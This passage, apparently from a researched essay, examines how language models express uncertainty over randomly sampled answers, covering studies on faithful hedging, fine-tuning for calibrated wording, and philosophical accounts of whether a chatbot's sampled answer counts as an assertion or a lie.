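How the researchers resampled matters as well. To measure confidence in a step, Gani and colleagues kept the earlier steps and sampled ten continuations from that point. Their result is therefore a confidence given the reasoning so far. In the birth-year example, a trace that has settled on 1971 leads to that answer with probability 0.97, but only 0.106 of completely new runs would end there. The choice between these two numbers reverses the verdict on the final answer:

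| Final answer | Score if the trace is kept | Score if each run starts again |
|---|---|---|
| "She was born in 1971" (decisiveness 1) | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| The same year with a strong hedge (decisiveness 0.3) | 0.33 | 0.81 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for a user wondering whether another conversation would give the same year. Keeping the trace makes the hedge look too cautious.

The measure based on token probabilities has a different problem. It has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cut off anything above 1. Dividing by 10 would lower QwQ's average from 0.69 to roughly 0.56, below its decisiveness of 0.63, and the same traces would then count as sounding too sure.

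Correlations don't depend on the choice of divisor, but they show that the measures disagree about which traces are confident. Across traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities but at only 0.10 with confidence based on repeated sampling. The finding that reasoning models sound too unsure is therefore less certain than the finding that ordinary models state inconsistent answers without hedging. The metacognitive prompts that had raised ordinary models' scores barely changed faithfulness in the reasoning traces.

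### Describing the whole spread in one reply

A hedge on one year still leaves out the other years the model might have given. A more informative reply would be "Most likely 1961, but possibly 1963, and less probably 1958 or 1971." This reply would match the model's spread of answers, whichever year a single sample would have produced.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can write such replies. Their metric, SelfReflect, measures whether a summary is as informative as the model's sampled answers. They hide a word in a newly sampled answer and have another model guess it, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 earlier samples. A summary scores better when the two sets of guesses are closer. In a test on summaries of known quality, the metric gave a better score to a complete summary than to one with missing details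 for 94% of questions.

They compared several ways of writing the summary on 3,000 factual questions. The scores below are in thousandths, and lower is better.

| Model | Greedy answer | Asked to give all possibilities | Asked to reason first, then summarize | Shown 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
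| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking a model to describe its possible answers usually gave a worse description than the single greedy answer. This is partly because Qwen2.5 72B gave only one answer to about half of the questions, and for those, stating that answer alone is the ideal summary. On 36% of the questions, the model reasoned first and then listed several possibilities, even though its samples all agreed. Its greedy answers named only one possibility even on the 46% of questions where its samples differed. Models trained specifically to reason did no better. QwQ 32B scored 96 with a greedy answer and 105 when asked to describe the possibilities.

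When shown 20 of their own samples, 15 of the 16 ordinary models wrote a summary that improved on their greedy answer. The summaries for Qwen2.5 72B were about as good as those people wrote from its samples. These models can therefore describe a spread of answers they are shown, but they lack a reliable way to describe it without seeing the answers. Because summarizing samples is a reading task, doing it well is not evidence that a model can detect its own uncertainty.

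This distinction may not matter to a company that only wants better wording. It could run the sampling in the background and show the user only the summary. In these tests, that took about 4.5 seconds per question instead of 1.6. The summaries included the right answer for 76% of questions, compared with 71% for greedy answers, though naming more candidates makes this easier.

### Training a model to hedge

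Fine-tuning can reduce the need for repeated sampling when a model answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, did this with three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, estimated the model's confidence in each answer from the other nine, and added a matching hedge from a fixed scale. They then trained each model on its own hedged answers. The method doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

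On this scale, the four birth years would appear as follows:

| Confidence | Trained wording |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | It is possible that she was born in 1961. |
| 0.30 | It is unlikely that she was born in 1963. |
| 0.15 | It is almost impossible that she was born in 1958. |
| 0.10 | It is impossible that she was born in 1971. |

On new questions about little-known subjects, cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu 3 8B, from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo 2 13B. Prompting the same models to hedge had given scores of only 0.55 to 0.59. Both OLMo scores are above 0.75, higher than wording unrelated to confidence could score. OLMo 2 13B used a wide range of hedges, and assigning them to its answers at random would give a score of only a little over 0.6, so its result is further above chance than the comparison with 0.75 suggests.

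The training also worked for randomly sampled answers, which scored 0.76 for OLMo 2 13B, compared with 0.78 for greedy ones. The wording can therefore show that a sampled answer was an unlikely one. When asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, the model usually named Woody Allen and called this likely or certain. In one sample it named "Hartman Genus" instead, but wrote that this was almost impossible.

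This is possible even though the model picks one token at a time and cannot go back. In these examples, the hedge comes first, and the model then computes probabilities for names that fit it. In the birth-year example, a perfectly trained model would begin 10% of its replies with "It is impossible that" and complete them with 1971. That year would appear as often as before, but the random choice would now happen when the model picks the hedge.

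Eikema and colleagues also trained versions that add the hedge after the answer. These models have to estimate how probable a year was from the question and the year alone, because their earlier probabilities are not part of the text. They did worse, scoring 0.59 to 0.73. The researchers suggest that a hedge within the sentence is more natural and so easier to learn.

The training lowered OLMo 2 13B's accuracy by up to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and the position of the hedge, and barely changed how often the model gave each answer. But a good score does not guarantee a useful reply. OLMo 2 13B described 54% of its greedy answers to the questions about little-known subjects as "impossible" or "almost impossible". Someone who asks for a birth year and reads "It is impossible that she was born in 1971" has not received an answer. Most readers would also take the sentence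 as a confident denial, which is too strong for a year with a probability of 0.10.

Some of this mismatch comes from the choice of phrases, which is easy to change. A scale running from "highly improbable" to "definite" scored slightly better, at 0.80. The larger problem is that the model has to name an answer even when it has no good one. In those cases, a list of candidates or "I don't know" would be more informative.

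### Faithful wording without knowing the truth

Eikema and colleagues were able to train a model to hedge faithfully without an answer key, which illustrates the main argument of the 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues. To avoid all false statements, a model would have to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the studies Yona and colleagues review, confidence measures do this with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.85. Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of answers wrong. Withholding its least confident answers to reduce its errors to 5% also removed 52% of the right ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it removed about 28%.

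Hedging avoids this loss. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 in each of a hundred answers, and 60 of them are right. Refusing to answer would withhold the 60 correct answers along with the 40 errors, while stating all hundred flatly would mislead people 40 times. With a suitable hedge, users get the answers and a warning that the model might answer differently next time. To word the answers faithfully, the model only has to detect that its confidence is 0.6, not which 60 are right.

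Yona and colleagues conclude that faithful wording is achievable in principle, because everything it depends on is inside the system. Summarizing repeated samples already produces fairly faithful descriptions, which supports this conclusion. But information that researchers can get by running a model many times may not be available to the network in a single run. The network computes its logits before the system applies the temperature, so the logits alone don't determine whether 1961 will appear in 45% of replies or 62%. If the model writes a reasoning trace before answering, the network would also need to estimate which answers other possible traces would have produced.

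Faithful wording also does not correct confident errors. If a model gives 1961 a probability of 0.97 but the novelist was born in 1963, the unhedged answer "1961" is wrong and still scores 0.97 for faithfulness. Yona and colleagues accept this and argue that only better knowledge can correct such errors.

One objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that they mean factual questions, not creative writing, and that a long answer can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain. This reduces clutter but doesn't address users who prefer an assistant that sounds surer. Raters in the human evaluation in *MetaFaith* preferred the metacognitive replies 83% of the time, but the alternatives came from a simpler prompt that also asked for hedging, so the result doesn't show whether users prefer hedged answers to unhedged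 ones.

Yona and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that a model may copy the style of hedging without detecting its own uncertainty. It could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions someone obscure. This rule would often give the right result, because models tend to be less consistent about obscure subjects, but it would fail for an obscure novelist whose birth year the model gives consistently.

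The model that Eikema and colleagues tested used different hedges for two answers to the same question, Woody Allen and "Hartman Genus", so it can't have been reacting only to the question. It could still have learned to hedge strongly on odd-looking names. A better test would change the network's internal confidence while keeping the text the same, then check whether the hedge changed too.

Trained hedges can also become outdated. Eikema and colleagues matched the hedges to the answers each model would give at the time. If later training taught a model that the novelist was born in 1961, it might give that year every time and still call it only possible. Developers would then have to sample its answers and train the hedges again.

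## Is a low-probability answer drawn by chance the model's assertion?

Speakers take on more responsibility for a claim when they state it flatly than when they hedge it. This assumes the speaker can take responsibility, and philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can.

Suppose a chatbot answers "She was born in 1958," when the network gave 1958 a probability of 0.15 and 1961 a probability of 0.45. If chatbots don't assert anything, neither year would have been an assertion. If they do, there is still the question of whether the chatbot asserted 1958, since a random draw selected it over a year three times as probable.

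### What makes a sentence an assertion

We can't answer either question from grammar alone. A user who asks for the opening of a short story may also get the sentence "She was born in 1958", and nobody would complain that it was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* surveys accounts of what else an assertion requires.

One tradition treats assertion as the expression of belief. The speaker need not have the belief, since liars make assertions too. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish therefore say that speakers express a belief when they intend the hearer to take their words as a reason to think they have it. Bernard Williams gives a simpler account of sincere speakers, who just put their beliefs into words. He requires an intention only of insincere speakers.

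On both versions, the random draw makes it hard to count 1958 as an assertion. If the network has a belief about the novelist's birth year, it is unlikely to be 1958, so the answer doesn't express a belief. It could still be an insincere assertion, but that would require an intention to make the user think the chatbot believes it, and a random draw doesn't provide one. The answer 1961 has much the same problem, because a person with a credence of 0.45 in something doesn't believe it either.

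Peter Pagin's account depends less on the individual case, because it defines an assertion as an utterance that is informative on the face of it. Such an utterance has features, such as declarative form, that normally go with a speaker who says something partly because it is true and a hearer who raises their credence in it above 0.5. "She was born in 1958" has these features whatever produced it. A user who trusted it would become more than three times as confident in 1958 as the network's probability justifies.

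Timothy Williamson instead defines assertion by the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. An assertion that breaks the rule is still an assertion, because the rule still applies to it. Other philosophers replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief. The answer 1958 would break all of these rules if the novelist was born in 1961. If she was born in 1958, it would satisfy the truth rule by luck and still break the others.

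Even a high probability may not satisfy Williamson's rule. It seems wrong to tell someone that their lottery ticket has lost just because the odds against it are enormous. By the same reasoning, a speaker whose only ground for answering "1961" was a probability of 0.97 would not be entitled to state it flatly. On such accounts, the draw affects whether an assertion is proper but not whether it is an assertion.

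Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher suggests that a proper assertion doesn't even require belief. The teacher, Stella, knows that the scientific evidence favours evolution, and she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her statement seems to be a proper assertion. The example gives little support to the answer 1958, though, because Stella has strong evidence for what she says.

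Other philosophers define assertion by the commitments it creates. For Robert Brandom, someone who asserts a claim must defend it against reasonable challenges, and hearers may repeat it and draw conclusions from it. John MacFarlane adds that the speaker can escape this duty only by withdrawing the claim. These commitments don't depend on how likely the speaker was to say the words. A witness who names a year on a whim has to defend it just as much as a witness who is sure. But some versions require awareness. William Alston holds that speakers must knowingly make themselves liable to blame if the claim is false, which a chatbot may not be able to do.

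### Do chatbots meet the conditions?

Grammar is only part of the case for saying that chatbots make assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that people use chatbots because their answers are often informative, so being informative is arguably part of what the answers are for. Chatbots also seem to do different things with language, such as asking, warning, quoting and pretending. They behave much as asserters should, since they defend and explain their claims, usually avoid contradicting themselves and often back down when a claim proves unsupported.

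*The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and treats "The meeting is at 3 PM", from a model with no access to a calendar, as an assertion that claims knowledge. On this view, the answer "1958" is also an assertion, and an irresponsible one. But the paper assumes that producing such a sentence is enough to assert it, which is the point in dispute.

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two conditions for being able to assert. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function (roughly, their job is to be true or informative), and other people must be able to sanction the speaker. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first condition. Fine-tuning for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think the model still fails the second condition.

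As Williams and Bayne explain, this second condition has three parts. People must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints. People can track its credibility and it responds to their reports, yet it doesn't seem to assert anything, because losing credibility isn't bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn place chatbots in the same position as the thermometer because they see little reason to think that chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

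The random draw makes almost no difference on accounts whose conditions for assertion concern the speaker and not the individual sentence. One could object that the draw has no descriptive function. Training for correctness shapes the probabilities, while sampling varies the prose, and it was sampling that produced 1958 instead of the more probable 1961. But a system can have a descriptive function even if its output varies randomly, just as a thermometer with a flickering last digit still has the function of showing the temperature. The draw does make credibility harder to track, since two users may judge the same chatbot by different answers.

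Williams and Bayne take a middle position, arguing that chatbots do something similar to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day. They call the toddler's answer a proto-assertion, because the toddler has not quite asserted anything but is on the way to being able to. Chatbots have different strengths and weaknesses from toddlers, and may understand many words better.

Marks and Tegmark found a direction in the activations of two Llama models that corresponded to truth. Shifting the activations along this direction made the models treat false statements as true, and true statements as false. This suggests that the models have states somewhat like beliefs and that these states affect their output.

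If assertion comes in degrees, the random draw can affect how fully an answer counts as one. Suppose a chatbot gives 1961 with probability 0.97, and an internal marker of truth also favours that year. The answer 1961 then has a belief-like state behind it, along with the other features of an assertion. The answer 1958 probably lacks such a state, but it still comes from a system meant to inform people, and the chatbot will probably defend it. That makes 1958 a weaker assertion than 1961, but still much more of an assertion than a thermometer reading is.

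In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. If they are right, a model's answer "She was born in 1958" is not an assertion, because it doesn't mean anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she means. If she means the animal and the object is a cricket bat, she has said something false, even if everyone around her assumes she meant the cricket bat. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out the same sentence, it would mean nothing, but people could still read it as being about an animal by pretending that an English speaker had written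 it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning and think it explains how people can learn things from chatbots.

One argument that models lack the intentions needed for assertion is based on random sampling. When someone asks Sita for directions, she can word her answer in many ways, but every wording gives the route she believes is right. A model running at a temperature above zero chooses among tokens that don't share a meaning, and it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

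This contrast applies only to draws that change what the reply means, such as the draw of the year. When a chatbot opens with "She was born in" or "Her birth year was", it picks between two wordings of the same answer, much as Sita does. If one answer has a probability of 0.97, nearly all the variation is in the wording. So the argument counts against an intention to say 1958, but not against an intention to say that Paris is the capital of France, which a model will repeat almost every time.

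Hattiangadi and Schoubye have other arguments meant to cover every output. One is that a model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the vector the network starts with. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the network then updates each vector using the words before it. For example, it can combine "Michael" and "Jordan" and retrieve the information that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

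Airport announcements pose a difficulty for any argument that chatbots cannot make assertions because they lack mental states. Passengers can learn about a gate change from a recorded or computer-generated announcement in the same way as from an employee. Defenders of chatbot assertion could therefore give up the word "assertion" and say that chatbots make "quasi-assertions", which transmit information just as well. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that human assertion transmits knowledge through cooperation.

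A cooperative speaker considers the hearer's purpose and tries to get things right for them. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect and argues that the hearer owes the speaker respect in return, since accepting it without returning it would be a kind of free riding. On this view, we owe language models no such respect, so they can't have shown us any, and therefore they neither cooperate nor assert. The claim that we owe them none is weak, because anyone unsure whether models have discursive respect should be equally unsure whether we owe them respect in return.

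Almotahari argues against the view that a hearer can gain knowledge from a statement if information inside the speaker reliably causes it. The network's information favoured 1961 and would lead to 1958 only three times in twenty. So even someone who holds this view and thinks that chatbots usually transmit knowledge should accept that the answer 1958 doesn't. It could still be an assertion, because Almotahari allows that some assertions fail to transmit knowledge.

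*Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, by Marsili, doesn't choose a single account of assertion and argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of it to different degrees. This view fits sampled answers well. If chatbots can have beliefs and make commitments, a nearly certain answer is an assertion on both belief-based and commitment-based accounts, but the low-probability answer 1958 is an assertion only on commitment-based ones.

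### A slip of the tongue, a guess and a die

Suppose chatbots can make assertions. It is easier to judge whether this one has asserted that the answer is 1958 if we compare it with people who say something they don't believe.

A biographer who means to say 1961 but says 1958 has made a slip of the tongue. Listeners may hold the biographer to 1958 until the biographer corrects it, but afterwards few would say the biographer had claimed it. The chatbot's answer is different because it did not replace an intended year, and the sampler worked as designed. The chatbot is also unlikely to correct itself, because the rest of its reply will build on 1958.

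When a quiz contestant says "1958", listeners understand that it may be a guess. A guess also puts something forward as true in a sense, but listeners know not to rely on it. When someone asks a chatbot for a fact, neither the setting nor the wording marks the answer as a guess. Random sampling also selects answers differently from a person guessing. A contestant who thought 1961 three times as likely as 1958 would say 1961, but sampling can still produce 1958. Greedy decoding therefore resembles guessing more than random sampling does.

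A closer comparison is a librarian who can't decide which of four years a woman was born in and rolls a twenty-sided die. The librarian assigns nine faces to 1961, six to 1963, three to 1958 and two to 1971. The die lands on 1958, and the librarian tells a visitor, "She was born in 1958." Though bad, this is an assertion because the librarian intends the visitor to believe it and must defend it or take it back. Chance selected the year, but the librarian chose to follow the die and to tell the visitor the result.

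So randomness alone doesn't prevent a statement from being an assertion. But the network didn't decide to use random sampling. It is more like an assistant who writes down the odds for a colleague, who then rolls the die and announces the result. At most, the assistant has asserted the odds. Whether 1958 is "the model's" assertion depends partly on what "the model" means. The network alone is like the assistant, while the whole system, including the sampler, is closer to the librarian, provided that the system can intend something or commit itself.

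A reasoning trace changes the comparison because the system can settle on a year before it answers. In the earlier example, if the system settles on 1961 in its trace, the probability that it then answers 1958 is 0.01, and that answer would be very much like a slip of the tongue. If the system settles on 1958 in its trace, the answer states a conclusion it had already reached, even though chance helped determine that conclusion.

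### Can a chatbot adopt the answer afterwards?

Suppose the user asks "Are you sure?" and the chatbot replies "Yes, she was born in 1958." According to commitment-based accounts of assertion, a speaker who had asserted that she was born in 1958 should either defend the claim this way or withdraw it.

But standing by a sentence doesn't usually change what the speaker did when they first said it. If the biographer's slip went unnoticed and the biographer later insisted on 1958, the later statement would be an assertion, but the original would still be a slip. Likewise, a chatbot's confirmation may be a new assertion that doesn't show whether the original sentence was one.

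The confirmation is also poor evidence that the first answer was the chatbot's own. A developer can insert "She was born in 1958" into a conversation's record as one of the chatbot's earlier replies, and the chatbot may then defend it. As Beckmann and Butlin point out, the network processes text with the same weights whether it is reading or writing. If the record is identical, the calculations don't show who produced the sentence. So if defending a sentence afterwards were enough to make it the chatbot's assertion, a chatbot could have asserted something it never produced.

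A chatbot might instead reply "I apologize, she was born in 1961." This looks like withdrawing an assertion, which would make sense only if the chatbot had made one. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots can neither assert nor apologize because they lack beliefs and intentions, and that an apology also requires social standing and attitudes towards oneself. Even if the paper is right about apologies, a speaker can withdraw a claim without apologizing for it.

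How the chatbot responds to reasons is more informative than whether it stands by its answer. A chatbot that sticks with 1958 when the user only sounds doubtful, but drops it when shown a birth certificate with a different year, behaves as a committed speaker should. If it changes its answer at any sign of doubt, it would abandon a correct year just as easily. One reply isn't enough to distinguish these patterns, because the reply is a random sample.

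The second "1958" is more plausibly an assertion than the first. When the chatbot gave its first answer, 1961 was three times as likely as 1958. When it confirms that answer, the conversation already contains 1958, so the network will probably favour that year, and the system is then restating a position it already holds.

### Whose assertion would it be?

A user sees one name and one continuous conversation, but several things could count as the speaker. Beckmann and Butlin set out the main candidates, drawing on work by the philosopher David Chalmers:

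| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network, as defined by its design and weights | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | A particular piece of hardware running the model | One conversation can move between servers, and one server can handle many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | A conversation can switch to a different model |
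| Thread | The successive virtual instances that continue one conversation | It may be spread across several models and many machines |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the thread as what we talk to and calls it a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs". Roughly, its behaviour makes sense if we interpret it as having beliefs, whether or not it has a mind. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is a real cart with particular things in it even though computers around the world maintain it jointly.

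Suppose two users ask at the same time when the novelist was born, and get the answers 1958 and 1961. The network has contradicted itself if it is the speaker, but if each thread is a separate speaker, the threads only disagree with each other. The first thread can also stay consistent with 1958, for example when it later works out her age.

But the thread's quasi-belief arises too late to have caused the answer. Before the draw, the thread was more likely to output 1961 than 1958. It became disposed to treat 1958 as the novelist's birth year only after the sampler had selected it, so the sentence created the quasi-belief that it seems to express. This is a problem for accounts on which an assertion puts an existing belief into words, but not for accounts on which an assertion is supposed to create a commitment.

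The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because only the transcript and the model's unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. If the speaker had to be a single pass through the network, it could produce only one token, so no speaker would have produced the whole sentence about 1958.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that each step also draws on the calculations the network made at earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the step at the 101st token uses 64,000 connections to those calculations, one for each combination of 8 attention heads, 80 layers and 100 earlier tokens. Each carries 128 numbers. They conclude that the virtual instance is a stronger candidate than Birch allows, and stronger than the thread, because a different model can't continue these calculations in the same way.

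These connections may also preserve some of the original uncertainty. The network compared the four years when it reached the words "born in", and later steps can use part of that computation. So even after the model has answered 1958, it could still have access to information that favours 1961, though the text doesn't show it.

The speaker might also be a character that the model plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains this with the game of twenty questions. The user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, without choosing an object. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different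 object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start.

Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works in a similar way. At any point, many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new piece of text rules some out. In the birth-year example, the compatible characters would include an assistant who believes the novelist was born in 1961 and another who believes she was born in 1958. The random draw determines which one answers the user.

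Within the role-play, "She was born in 1958" is then a sincere assertion by a character who believes it. The probability of 0.15 is the chance that this character would appear, not how strongly the character believes the answer. Outside the role-play, Shanahan and colleagues deny that a chatbot can assert a falsehood in good faith, because there is no "true authentic voice" behind the characters.

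Their argument was about models that had only been pretrained. Current chatbots have had further training that gives them a much steadier character, but this doesn't settle which birth year the model believes, since a consistently polite and careful assistant could believe either 1961 or 1958. A reasoning trace can help more. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could play twenty questions properly by first writing down an object in a hidden monologue.

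In a later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says that we can be less cautious about using the word "belief" as systems gain abilities such as retrieving web pages. If a chatbot looks up the novelist and finds 1958 on her publisher's website, we have much better grounds for saying that it asserts that year than if the sampler happened to select it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether such characters are real. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that they are, and that each emerges from a conversation between a user and one or more models. On that view, the character that asserts 1958 is not part of the network. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) is more sceptical. It objects to assuming that there is a single speaker behind the "I" on the screen, since the output may come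 from several models, a database and a search tool.

The speaker could be a person or company that uses the chatbot as a proxy. Williams and Bayne discuss Philip Nickel's example of a father who makes a request through his eight-year-old daughter when he sends her to buy flour. This account fits a police department that endorses the traffic fines its AI system issues. It fits a general-purpose chatbot less well, because nobody at the company decided to tell the user anything about the novelist, let alone that she was born in 1958.

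The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that a chatbot's output need not reflect any commitment of the model that produced it. The model's task resembles guessing how a script will continue. Someone could become very good at guessing an assistant's next line without agreeing with it or identifying with the assistant. The probabilities for the four years may then show uncertainty about what the assistant will say, even if the assistant is sure of whichever year it gives.

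Shiller also doubts that the sampler should have so much influence over what we take a model to think. The sampler is a short program that engineers can replace without changing the network. Suppose they replaced it with one that always selected the third most probable year. Every user would then read 1958, but the network would still assign the highest probability to 1961, so it would be odd to say that its opinion had changed.

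This is a good reason not to treat 1958 as the network's assertion, but a weaker reason not to treat it as the whole system's, since the new sampler would change what the system tells people and later defends. The comparison with a script also fits less well after post-training. If training has rewarded correct answers, the network's task is no longer only to guess what an assistant would say.

People's answers vary too. Someone with a vague memory of the novelist's biography might say 1961 on Monday and 1958 on Thursday, depending on what they have just read or on random activity in the brain. Both would be assertions. So the fact that the chatbot might answer differently another time doesn't show that it failed to assert this answer.

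The person and the chatbot still differ in when the variation occurs. By the time the person speaks on Thursday, 1958 has usually come to mind, and the words express that thought. When a chatbot answers directly, all four years remain possible until the sampler selects one. But if the chatbot first settles on 1958 in its reasoning trace, the random choice comes before the answer, as it does for the person, and it is much harder to say why only the person has made an assertion.

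## Is such an answer a lie, an honest mistake or a misreport of uncertainty?

Suppose the chatbot says of a novelist, "She was born in 1958," even though the network gave 1958 a probability of 0.15 and 1961 a probability of 0.45. A person who said this while thinking 1961 three times as likely would seem to be lying. But the chatbot had nothing to gain by misleading anyone about the novelist's age, and sampling again would probably have produced a different year.

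The sentence states that the novelist was born in 1958, and its unhedged wording implies that the speaker is sure of this, or knows it. If she was born in 1958, the sentence is true, but a reader who thinks the chatbot was sure of the year is still mistaken.

### What a flat statement conveys

It seems wrong to tell someone "Your lottery ticket lost" based only on the odds, though "Your ticket almost certainly lost" would be fine. Williamson's rule that we should assert only what we know would explain the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that a rule requiring justification explains it equally well, and some deny that the unhedged statement is always improper.

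Another explanation needs no special rule for assertion. Peter Unger and Michael Slote held that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it. If so, the flat statement about the ticket is wrong simply because it misleads the holder, who will assume that the speaker has seen the result.

By this standard, a flat "1961" is misleading too, because a system that gives 1961 a probability of 0.45 doesn't know the year. A probability of 0.97 is harder to judge, because the number alone doesn't show where it comes from. If it comes from many sources that state her birth year, the model is in much the same position as a person who has read the year somewhere, and people can know birth years that way. But it could instead come from a general pattern, such as the usual age of first-time novelists, which would make it more like the lottery odds.

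A flat statement may also need more support when the stakes are higher. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a cook has defrosted a curry and remembers, without being certain, making it for a vegan dinner. The cook may properly tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, "There is no cheese in this curry," but not a guest with a deadly allergy to it. Likewise, a birth year stated without a hedge might be good enough for someone settling an argument at dinner, but not for someone ordering a gravestone.

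G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "She was born in 1958, but I don't believe it", even though the sentence could easily be true, since people fail to believe many true things. Moore's explanation is that the speaker implies belief in the first half by asserting it, then denies that belief in the second half. Williamson finds the sentence just as odd with "know" in place of "believe", and takes this as further support for the knowledge rule.

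A chatbot that also reported the network's probabilities would say something like, "She was born in 1958, but 1961 is three times as likely." The answer "She was born in 1958" sounds normal only because it omits that 1961 is more likely.

### Judging assertions and making them

Language models treat Moore's sentences as odd. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether a speaker's statements made sense. Some were Moorean, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Others ended harmlessly ("but that's okay") or contradicted themselves ("but it isn't"). Overall, the models accepted the Moorean sentences less often than the harmless ones and more often than the contradictions, as people do.

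The models' judgements also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then added "but I don't believe that", which is a sensible comment. Acceptance of the Moorean sentences rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of the harmless sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

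Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They asked each model what Robin might say in various situations and, separately, which situations could lead Robin to say a given sentence. When Robin had good evidence for something but didn't believe it, most models predicted that Robin would go by belief and deny the claim. Yet many of them also named this situation as a likely source of the Moorean sentence, even though their predictions implied that Robin would never say it there. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. In the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5, over 89% of reasoning traces mentioned Moore by name, and the researchers conclude that the models were recalling a rule about the paradox.

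The study covers the model's judgements about what Robin may say, but doesn't connect them to the model's own answers. A model could pass every part of the study and still answer 1958 when it gives that answer a probability of 0.15. The rule it has learned applies to sentences that include "but I don't believe it". A chatbot can follow that rule by never adding those words, which leaves the reader less well informed than the absurd sentence would.

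### Lying without being certain

The usual definition of a lie requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, argues that this is too strict. Suppose Kermit has a credence of 0.25 that there are cookies in the jar and tells Elmo that there are. He is lying, even though he isn't certain that there are none. Marsili therefore counts an assertion as a lie if the speaker thinks they are more confident that it is false than that it is true.

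If the network's probabilities were credences, both years would meet this condition, because the credence that the answer is wrong would be 0.85 for 1958 and 0.55 for 1961. The 1961 answer is close to the borderline, where Marsili expects people's intuitions to be unclear.

Krauss's rival condition separates the two years more sharply. Under it, speakers lie only if they expect a trusting hearer to end up with a less accurate credence. Suppose a user starts with a credence of 0.02 in each year and a flat answer raises it to 0.80. Measured against the network's 0.15 for 1958, the user's credence goes from 0.13 too low to 0.65 too high. Measured against its 0.45 for 1961, the user's credence goes from 0.43 too low to 0.35 too high, which is a slight improvement. Only the flat answer "1958" could then be a lie, although "1961" could be one too if it raised the user's credence above 0.88. Marsili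 rejects this condition because one can lie to people who already believe the falsehood, and whose credence therefore can't get any worse.

*Gradual Lies* (2026) treats lying as a matter of degree, because both belief and the strength of an assertion come in degrees. "I think" weakens an assertion and "I swear" strengthens it. If the degree of a lie is the difference between the strength of the assertion and the degree of belief, an unhedged answer of 1958 scores 0.85 and an unhedged 1961 scores 0.55. Yona and colleagues penalize the same gaps in their faithfulness scores but don't call them lies.

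The case for calling either answer a lie has two weaknesses. First, the probabilities may not be credences, and on Hofweber and colleagues' definition the model's credence in 1961 was 0.60, so that answer would not be a lie. Second, Marsili's condition concerns how confident speakers think they are, and a chatbot with no view of its own confidence can't go against that view. Kirchhof and colleagues found that models usually describe the spread of their own answers badly unless they can see samples of those answers.

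### How tests of lying treat an unstable answer

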